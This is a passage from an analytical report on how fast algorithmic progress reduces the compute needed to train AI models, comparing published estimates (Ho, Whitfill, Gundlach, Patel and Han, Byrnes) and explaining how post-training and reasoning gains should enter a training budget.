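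Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations in which the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The method's estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between a developer's skill and the size of its data set was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ in skill, which he had to assume.

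A rate as low as 1.12x is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. Epoch AI estimates 2x to 5x a year from the MMLU scores of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. The falling cost of matching GPT-2 with nanochat implies about 1.9x a year after removing hardware gains of 1.3x. Hernandez and Brown ran the programs themselves, so their 1.7x does not depend on a statistical fit to separate the effect of compute from that of date. Whitfill's objection is a good reason to distrust the central estimate of 2.8x, but it does not make 1.12x the most likely value.

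Mertens and colleagues later dropped the assumption of equal quality. They fitted an equation to 809 models with a separate constant for each of ten major developers and for three groups of smaller ones. The most efficient developer got 61 times as much out of its compute as the small developers did, and even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between the first period, centered on spring 2023, and the last, centered on late 2024. Over the roughly 1.6 years between those dates, that is about 3.5x a year. On a test of difficult mathematics, the shared gain was 11-fold, or about 4.5x a year.

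This answers only part of the objection. Including a constant for each developer removes lasting differences between companies, but it doesn't correct for a company that improves faster than its rivals or puts its best methods into its largest models. Whitfill proposes addressing the problem with experiments that deliberately vary compute or algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues have since run some, though only with small models.

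One recent result suggests slower progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses several thousand models and six benchmarks to estimate the highest scores developers can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. The paper fits these limits to earlier generations of models and checks them against later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the old limits still described the new models well, with an error below 2%. The limit kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. If better methods were cutting the compute needed several-fold each year, one would expect the limits to rise on most benchmarks. However, a limit would also look stable on a benchmark where the best models already score close to the maximum.

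### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The loss on old collections of text is a poor guide to what current models can do, and newer benchmarks do not last. Models typically go from failing most of the questions to answering nearly all of them within a year or two, which is too short for a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that

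score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Since many models took several of the same tests, the fit can compare two models that never took the same one.

The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best available models have gained about 0.55 units a year. The scale uses neither dates nor compute figures, so the trend it is meant to measure is not built into it.

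To turn capability into a rate of algorithmic progress, the team estimated *k* from three generations of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. Each generation includes several sizes trained with the same methods and data, so differences in capability within a generation come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Leading models improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explains. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, the paper's main estimate of *a*.

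The three generations separately imply very different rates. The first LLaMA implies 5x a year (95% interval 2x to 10x), LLaMA 2 implies 4x (1x to 10x) and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x (7x to 50x). The paper's overall range of 1x to 50x runs from the lowest end of these intervals to the highest, so it is not a confidence interval for the figure of 6x. Epoch AI's later table lists the range as 2x to 50x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

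They also tried several other approaches on the same data:

- An ordinary least-squares fit, which estimates *k* and *b* together from all the models, gave 20x a year with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x. It suffers most from the overlap between compute and date.
- Estimating *k* first from all the models, ignoring dates, gave 2.7x, with an interval of 1.1x to 6.5x. This is probably too low, because models with more compute also tend to have newer methods, and *k* picks up the benefit of both.
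- Tracking the least compute within narrow bands of capability gave a median of about 10x. The results for the ten bands ran from 2x to 400x. The band from 1.2 to 1.5 gave 400x, while the overlapping band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10x.

The same researchers got central estimates from 2.7x to 20x per year using the same capability scores. Compounded over five years, those two rates differ by a factor of about 22,000. Collecting more scores of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because most of it comes from how much of the improvement the researchers attributed to compute in each approach. Better evidence on *k* would help more, and it could come from more model families, each trained with one set of methods at many sizes.

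Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies publicly report with benchmarks they don't. Models scored an average of 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. It equals about a fifth of a year's improvement or, at the average *k*, a factor of two in training compute. A constant advantage of that size would have little effect on an estimate covering several years, but one that grew with each generation of models would inflate the rate. The test also cannot detect tuning that raises scores on both groups of benchmarks without making the models more useful.

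### Using the length of tasks

Another measure of capability is closer to what an AGI program wants to buy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used it to estimate algorithmic progress. With every growth rate expressed as a natural logarithm per year, their formula is

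algorithmic progress = (growth of time horizon ÷ elasticity) − growth of training compute

The elasticity is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The estimate of about 0.45 is based on two model families with several sizes each, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The resulting rate of algorithmic progress is 3.5x a year (a natural log of 1.265), with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. Epoch AI's table rounds this to 3x, with an interval of 2x to 40x.

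The interval is so wide because the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is sensitive to the elasticity. Time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year. If training compute grew 4x a year, a logarithmic rate of 1.39, then algorithmic progress is 3.5x a year with an elasticity of 0.45, 1.8x with 0.6 and 7.4x with 0.35. Two model families are not enough to rule out either 0.6 or 0.35, and one of them is Llama 3.1, which gave the suspicious result on the other scale.

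This estimate has an advantage over the one from 2024 because it includes at least some gains from post-training and measures progress on practical work, mostly in software. Whitfill and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope figure and warn against applying it far beyond the two model families.

### Anson Ho's judgment and the latest figures

Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. His best guess was about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This is higher than most estimates above, partly because he meant it to cover all training compute, including post-training. The published studies mainly reflect pretraining, since companies disclose too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend.

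Ho warned readers not to trust any single number, including his own, which he said might change from day to day. The error bars on the pretraining estimates he collected run from 1.1x to 300x a year. The data are scarce, and the statistical assumptions are doubtful enough that relaxing some of them could change an estimate by almost a factor of ten. He called Whitfill's objection to his own 2024 paper potentially devastating. He also thought tuning to benchmarks should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

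Ho still thinks that progress of several times a year is likely. Different methods all allow for that rate, and it fits the figures for image recognition, the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, and the 4x a year suggested by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2025 papers both use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and Llama 3.1, so an error in either would affect both results. The evidence Ho cites also supports "several times a year" better than 10x, which he bases more on his view of post-training.

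Publications since then have mostly repeated older figures. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) adopts the 6x estimate. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a policy paper, gives a range of 3x to 60x, which includes Scher's estimates of 16x to 60x. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) treats the effect of better algorithms on capability as the best measured of the four quantities in its model, but it notes that current estimates assume the same savings at every scale and calls for measurements at several scales.

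*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives the newest overall figure, 2.5x a year with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x, by pooling four existing estimates. The main estimate, about 3.2x a year, measures how quickly the compute needed to run a model fell, for a given score on a science test. The other three concern training, so the pooled figure mixes running and training efficiency and needs adjustment before a planner uses it as a value of *a* for training. Tadepalli used the figure to judge whether AI research could speed itself up without additional chips. He found that the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all his other inputs combined.

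For pretraining alone, the studies that do the most to separate the effects of methods and compute give central values of about 3x to 6x a year. None of them can rule out 2x. Choosing between 3x and 10x still depends heavily on judgment, and the choice changes a five-year budget by a factor of about 400. The table converts all the estimates to yearly factors.

| Source | Period | Stage of training | Method | Value per year | Interval |
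|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 2012–2019 | All training, image classifiers | Fixed capability | 1.7x | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, first version | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | Equation, preferred form | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, conference version | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | Equation, many forms pooled | 3.0x | 1.5x–64x (labeled both 90% and 95%) |
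| Ho and colleagues, 2024, conference version | 2019–2023 | Pretraining | Fixed capability | 1.7x and 2.0x | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main estimate | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | Equation, *k* from LLaMA models | 6x | 1x–50x (span of three 95% intervals) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | Equation, *k* from all models | 2.7x | 1.1x–6.5x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | Equation, ordinary least squares | 20x | 7x–40x (95%) |
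| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | Fixed capability | 10x | 2x–400x (lowest and highest band) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 2019–2025 | Mostly pretraining, some post-training | Equation, time horizons | 3.5x | 1.9x–37x (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 2022–2025 | Mostly pretraining | Equation, separate constants for developers | 3.5x (from 7.5x over about 1.6 years) | None given |
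| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, February 2026 | Current rate | All training | Judgment | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Recent years | Training and running models, mixed | Pool of four estimates | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

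## How much of the measured gain comes from larger training runs and better data

The central estimates of 3x to 6x a year for pretraining cover a period when developers enlarged their training runs almost every year and spent heavily on data. The compute requirement may fall more slowly for a program that holds its compute flat or cannot get comparable data.

### The search for a 22,000-fold gain

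Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 fit. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a small language model at a time with an older version and measuring how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested five parts, including the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) and the method for keeping track of word order.

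Most of the newer versions saved less than a factor of 2, and their combined saving was smaller than the product of their separate savings. The team compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the network design that most language models used before the Transformer. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

Some innovations were too hard to test in this way, so the team took figures from other papers. These were about 2x for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), up to 3x for better data, and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The tested and borrowed gains multiply to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

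### Savings that grow with the training run

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. For both designs, loss fell with compute along a power law:

loss = floor + *A* × compute^(−α)

The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. By these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute multiplies the compute gap, meaning how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match it, by about 2.4 (10 raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1). The gap was 7.9x for a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29x at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Both gap figures come from the newest version of the paper and are slightly higher than in earlier versions.

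The other large change whose benefit depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into bigger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a recipe known as Chinchilla scaling. The older advice wastes little compute in a run of about 10²⁰ FLOP but a lot in much larger ones.

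Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the size of a notable training run in 2023. In the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they could account for 6,930x of the 22,000x. Scale-dependent innovations contributed close to 90% of that on a logarithmic scale. The newest version lowers the gain accounted for to about 3,360x, which is the product of 352x from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7x from Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6x from everything else.

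A gain of 6,930x over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is 2.23x a year. This differs from growth of 223% a year, which would multiply by 3.23 each year and compound to about 400,000x. The newest total gives 2.1x a year. The original 22,000x, spread over the same eleven years, is 2.5x a year, so the annual rates are closer together than the totals are.

The main objection is that the experiments were tiny. The largest runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the final experiments took only three days on eight chips, so the headline totals depend on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year. The LSTM's exponent is the less reliable of the two, because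 researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. Better LSTM tuning might narrow the gap between the exponents.

Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than the paper estimates. The paper treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2x, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20x at 10²⁰. In both, the gain kept growing with compute. A comment under *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* suggests that the 2x figure is low because mixture-of-experts and dense models need very different amounts of data for the same compute, and a study that doesn't tune each separately will understate the gain.

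### A growing lead over an obsolete method

Once developers have switched to Transformers, larger training runs increase the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs but do not reduce the FLOP needed for any fixed capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary industry that adopts the Transformer in 2018 and makes no other algorithmic changes until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a comparison with LSTMs shows a further tenfold gain in efficiency over that period, even though the algorithms have not improved.

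In a similar case, Gundlach and colleagues take a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each with more training compute than the last. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers with the gain from mixture-of-experts held at 2x. A program that starts now already uses Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, so it needs a rate measured against today's methods.

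Forethought used an earlier version of the paper to estimate how much of the historical gain would have occurred without larger runs. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These gains are about 3.5x and 1.9x a year. Over five years, the first rate would cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 510 and the second by about 23. Even the lower figure is high for a new program, because most of the 155-fold gain still comes from the switch to Transformers.

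It is less clear how much this problem affects the 2024 estimate. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that Ho and colleagues had models of different sizes from different years. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should in principle have found no progress. But later models in their data also tended to use more compute, which weakens that check. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few changes whose benefits depend on scale.

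Scale dependence can also help a program with an ambitious target. If the target would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, a new scale-dependent innovation would save more compute at that scale than in any current model. But the innovation may look useless in small trials, so a program that never trains a large model could fail to discover it.

### How the method of measurement changes the rate

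Companies can measure efficiency directly, but growing compute can inflate their results too. Davidson (2026) shows how in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, using an example with invented numbers. He was asking whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips, but the example applies to any program with flat compute.

A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods in 2026. It measures progress by the compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model, which is 10²⁶ FLOP. The new methods are therefore 3.3 times as efficient, which Davidson rounds to 3x.

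If the company had kept its compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2026 methods would have produced a somewhat weaker model. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, so the gain would have been 2.5x. The same new methods produce a larger gain in the larger run.

If both rates held for five years, a planner who used 3.3x for a program with flat compute would underestimate the cost of the final run by a factor of about 4. Davidson guesses that the rumors of 10x a year inside AI companies come from the first kind of calculation.

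He still thinks the bias is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. If training compute triples in a year, it grows only about 1.3-fold in a quarter, so little of a new method's measured gain can come from the larger run. Each comparison also starts from the previous quarter's methods, so the growing lead of an older innovation, such as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM, doesn't affect the measured gain.

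Davidson's reply is a good defense of frequent internal measurements, if companies make them. He is guessing that they do, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right. His reply is a much weaker defense of the published estimates available to a government, since most of those were fitted to models from several years in which training compute was growing.

### Better models without larger runs

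Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that fast progress does not always need larger training runs. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some of the most capable in the industry, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. He credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement, as Taiwan's Liberty Times reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

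The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Anthropic has not published how much each new method saved, so outsiders cannot calculate an annual rate from the statement. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that some of the gain also comes from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture.

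Anthropic's total compute spending was still growing about 4x a year, mostly for research and development. A government that copied only the modest final training runs could fall behind if it did not also fund the experiments that made them possible.

Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, reports an even larger saving in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It says it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP, in a run that took around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and cost about $0.5m. Magic calculates that the saving over the DeepSeek model was 45x on research papers and 127x on mathematical reasoning. The company says only that it had been accumulating improvements for "a while", so the result can't be converted into a value of *a*. It does show that a developer can find large savings in runs far smaller than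 the biggest ones.

Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of the differences in performance among frontier models, while a developer's own methods matter more below the frontier. Planners who aim to match frontier models should therefore not expect efficient methods alone to make up for much less compute.

### The contribution of data

Better training data may matter more than better algorithms. Between 2022 and 2024, developers changed the basic design of their models relatively little, but they filtered web text more carefully, paid experts to write questions and worked solutions, and generated artificial examples for the tasks they wanted models to perform. A rate calculated only from compute and capability includes the effects of all this data work as algorithmic progress. Ho now thinks that most of the measured progress might come from better data.

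Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining old algorithms with new data and new algorithms with old data. They chose one public training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They compared the models by their average score on ten relatively easy tests, because loss on a fixed text would not be a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

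At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold (1.51x a year), and six years of better algorithms reduced it 3.7-fold (1.24x a year). Changing both together, from the 2019 combination to the 2025 one, reduced it about 15-fold (1.57x a year). That is a third of the 44-fold reduction that multiplying the separate factors would predict. A planner who multiplies separate estimates for data and algorithms may therefore overstate the combined gain.

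These rates probably understate progress at the frontier. The runs were small, and some innovations save more in larger models or with longer texts. The data came mostly from different selections of the same web crawl, so the experiment didn't measure the gains from expert-written or artificial data. The results also depend on the choice of tests. A collection called the Pile did worse than an older one, perhaps because its code, patents and scientific papers helped little with general multiple-choice questions.

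The balance could also change in large models. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and overly strict filtering leaves so little text that developers must repeat it many times. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering helps less as compute rises, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Algorithms may also contribute more than the 3.7x figure indicates, since many of them make very large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits.

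### Paying for efficiency

If much of the gain comes from data, a program has to buy or produce data to get the full benefit of *a*. Suppose a planner assumes *a* = 3, and data contributes the same share of progress as in Patel and Han's experiment, about two-thirds on a logarithmic scale. If the program gets the new algorithms but no new data, its compute requirement would fall by a factor of only about 1.46 a year. After five years, it would have fallen by a factor of 6.6 instead of 243.

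The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on what data is worth. An improvement of 1.51x reduces the cost of a final run by 34%. For a run that would otherwise cost $1bn, this saves about $340m, and a program that pays more than that for the data loses money on the run. It may still recover the extra spending if it can use the data in experiments and later models. Good data is therefore worth much more to a program with large runs than to a program with small runs.

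Some of the most useful data comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that the computation needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen by about 3x a year. A reader objected that distillation should give only a large one-time reduction. Byrnes replied that the larger models keep improving, so a developer who distills a newer one can make the copy smaller and still match an older copy's scores.

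The smaller model's training cost excludes the cost of the larger model. Suppose a program spends $2bn training a large model and $100m distilling it into a small one that matches last year's $2bn model. The small run appears to show a 20-fold gain in efficiency, but the program has spent $2.1bn in total. The 20-fold figure is valid for budgeting only if the large model already exists for other reasons and the program is allowed to distill it.

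### Byrnes's breakdown and Amodei's 4x

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, puts the contribution of core algorithms much lower than the usual estimates do. He estimates that changes to the network design, the optimizer and similar parts have produced a combined gain of less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes 2x to 3x to mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5x to the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and perhaps another 2x to innovations they did not cover.

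The estimate is rough. Byrnes writes that he is not an expert in the subject, and he raised his total from 3–5x to 10x after readers criticized his first version. One of them listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and put the gain from one new optimizer at about 2x. Gundlach answered that his team's study covers only innovations up to 2023. Byrnes also counts better data, reinforcement learning and methods for handling long texts separately, so 30% a year is a low figure for only one part of *a*.

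His criticism of Dario Amodei is more useful for a budget. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that new ideas, more efficient use of hardware and new generations of hardware all shift the curve between cost and capability. He recalled that in 2020 his team had estimated the shift from algorithmic progress at 1.68x a year. He wrote that progress had probably sped up since, and that the old figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account". He guessed that the current rate was about 4x a year.

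Byrnes finds the number implausible as a rate for algorithms alone, since 4x a year over seven years would be about 16,000x. Readers replied that Amodei was describing the present rate and not a seven-year average, and Byrnes changed his wording, though he still thinks Amodei must have meant at least 3,000x over that time. He suspects that some gains appear in both Amodei's rate for algorithms and the usual figures for growth in computing power, and gives two examples of how this could happen:

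- A company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more of them, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. They might report a 1.5x gain, but utilization is where it started, and the company's growth in computing power already includes the new chips.
- A new chip does arithmetic faster at lower precision. Researchers adapt their training methods to use it, and the price of a run falls by a factor of 1.3. They might call this algorithmic progress, while anyone who compares chips by price and peak speed would count it as better hardware.

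Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Amodei counted gains in this way, but his wording suggests that the 4x includes hardware. If it does, dividing by *h* = 1.3 leaves about 3.1x a year for everything else, and dividing by 1.49 leaves 2.7x.

### Counting each gain once

A planner should not count the same gain under both *a* and *h*. In the cost formula for a training run, a change that reduces the FLOP a capability requires belongs in *a*, while a change that raises a chip's peak speed or lowers its price belongs in *h*. A change that keeps the chips busier belongs in utilization, which should be a separate line.

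The nanochat project, for example, matched GPT-2 seven years later for a six-hundredth of the original cost. Byrnes tries to explain the reduction by splitting it among its causes, but the split is his guess at what might have happened.

| Source of the saving | Total | Per year | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 1.29x | *h* |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 1.26x | *a* |
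| Better data | 8x | 1.35x | *a*, with the cost of the data as a separate expense |
| Software better suited to the hardware | 2.5x | 1.14x | Utilization |

*Byrnes's illustrative split of a 600-fold fall in cost.*

Only improvements in algorithms and data reduce the FLOP requirement. Together they cut it by 40x, or 1.7x a year. The 1.9x given earlier is higher because it also includes gains from better use of the chips.

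Utilization should be counted separately because it has a ceiling. A program whose chips run at 40% of peak speed can gain at most 2.5x from improving it, and past figures give little reason to expect even that much. One of Byrnes's readers collected figures that start at 30% for a single-chip experiment in 2019, peak at 55%, and end at 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. As clusters grew, engineers had to keep improving their software just to stop utilization from falling.

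Before using a published rate as *a*, a planner therefore has to check whether it measures operations or money. A rate based on the falling dollar cost of a capability already combines *a* and *h*, so the planner should use it in place of both. Suppose Amodei's 4x is such a rate and a planner multiplies it by *h* = 1.49. The planner would then be assuming that costs fall almost 6-fold a year, and the budget would be too small by a factor of 7 after five years and 54 after ten.

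## Post-training and reasoning gains, and how to add them to pretraining gains

The published rates of 3x to 6x a year mostly describe pretraining. Since late 2024, much of the improvement in leading models has come from post-training, often with little extra training compute. A budget that omits these gains will overestimate the compute a capability needs, but one that adds them incorrectly can underestimate it by an even larger factor.

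### Expressing a post-training gain as compute

To compare a post-training gain with a pretraining gain, researchers ask how much more pretraining would have produced the same improvement. The answer is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its performance.
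2. Apply the post-training technique and measure performance again.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the technique would need to perform that well.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The team ran no experiments and instead used results from other papers, which usually gave only a lower bound on the gain. In one paper, for example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters attempted each mathematics problem 100 times, and a second model, the verifier, picked the best attempt. This combination beat the ordinary version with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 26.

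| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to think step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a verifier | More than 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
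| Training the verifier on each step instead of the final answer | About 8 on mathematics | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

*Selected from the survey by Davidson and colleagues.*

These are old techniques, and today's models already use most of them. Epoch AI summarizes the usual gain from one technique as 5x to 30x. The survey is still useful because it shows how the unit can mislead. Google's researchers trained a model further on carefully cleaned scientific papers, and Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain at 5x on one set of mathematics problems and 1,700x on a harder set. More pretraining barely raised the score on the harder set, so even a moderate improvement equaled an enormous amount of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues found some of these figures implausibly high. They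 also suspected that combining several techniques on the same task would give much less than the product of their separate gains.

The definition can also mislead a planner who wants to save money, because it measures how much more pretraining an unimproved model would need to match the improved one, not how much pretraining the improved model could skip. Many post-training techniques help larger models more, and for these a gain of 10 does not let a program cut its pretraining to a tenth.

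### The gain from reasoning models

Reasoning models brought gains on many more tasks than most earlier techniques did. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of this improvement in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably built o1 from.

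They first fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models against pretraining compute. They then used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9x. They did the same with two mathematics tests, with other OpenAI reasoning models, and with two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the ordinary ones.

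Ho and Berg had very little data, and too few Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models had usable scores and compute figures for them to fit a curve. They also had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. OpenAI's o3, for instance, may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The newer GPT models on the curve had better pretraining methods as well as more compute. This makes compute look more effective than it is, so the true gain from reasoning could be larger than they estimated.

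The tenfold gain also includes the effect of longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Ho and Berg separate the two effects. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which on a logarithmic scale means about 3.2x each. Extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer, so a program that counts on the full 10x in its training budget must also budget for much longer answers. If it can't, it should count on a gain closer to 3x.

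Reasoning helped on most benchmarks, though on about 10% it made essentially no difference. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can reward the model automatically. They were small in creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. Since benchmarks overrepresent questions with checkable answers, 10x is probably too high for the average task in an AGI program meant to cover most cognitive work.

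### A smaller training run for GPT-5

OpenAI used this gain to make its next flagship model cheaper to train. Each earlier GPT had taken more training compute than its predecessor, but GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the saving with round figures. If GPT-4.5 took $200m of pretraining and $2m of post-training, the new reasoning techniques could match that performance with $20m of pretraining and the same $2m of post-training. The training cost would fall from $202m to $22m, a factor of 9.2.

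Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would presumably have given an even better result. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and post-training data to do this, and was under competitive pressure to release something soon. A public program may face the same limits. A method that works on a medium-sized model can need many more experiments before it works on the largest one.

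GPT-5 came out about five months after GPT-4.5. A 9.2-fold saving in that time is equivalent to well over 100x a year. That rate is a poor basis for a budget, because most of the saving came from one new approach that OpenAI could adopt only once.

### One gain or a gain every year

Over a long program, whether a post-training gain recurs matters more than how large it is at first. If pretraining progress is *a* = 3 per year, it reduces the compute requirement by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, over five years. A single tenfold gain from post-training raises the total reduction to 2,430. If post-training instead adds a 3x gain every year, the total reduction is 9⁵, or 59,049.

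| Post-training gain | Total reduction after five years | Equivalent annual rate | Hardware cost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 243x | 3.0x | $1.1bn |
| 10x once | 2,430x | 4.8x | $111m |
| 3x every year | 59,049x | 9.0x | $4.6m |

*Illustration: pretraining at 3x a year, $1 trillion of hardware today, h = 1.3.*

A one-time gain of 10x averages 1.6x a year over five years, or 1.26x a year over ten. If a planner sees a tenfold gain in one year and mistakenly enters it as an annual rate, it compounds to 100,000x over five years, before adding any pretraining gains.

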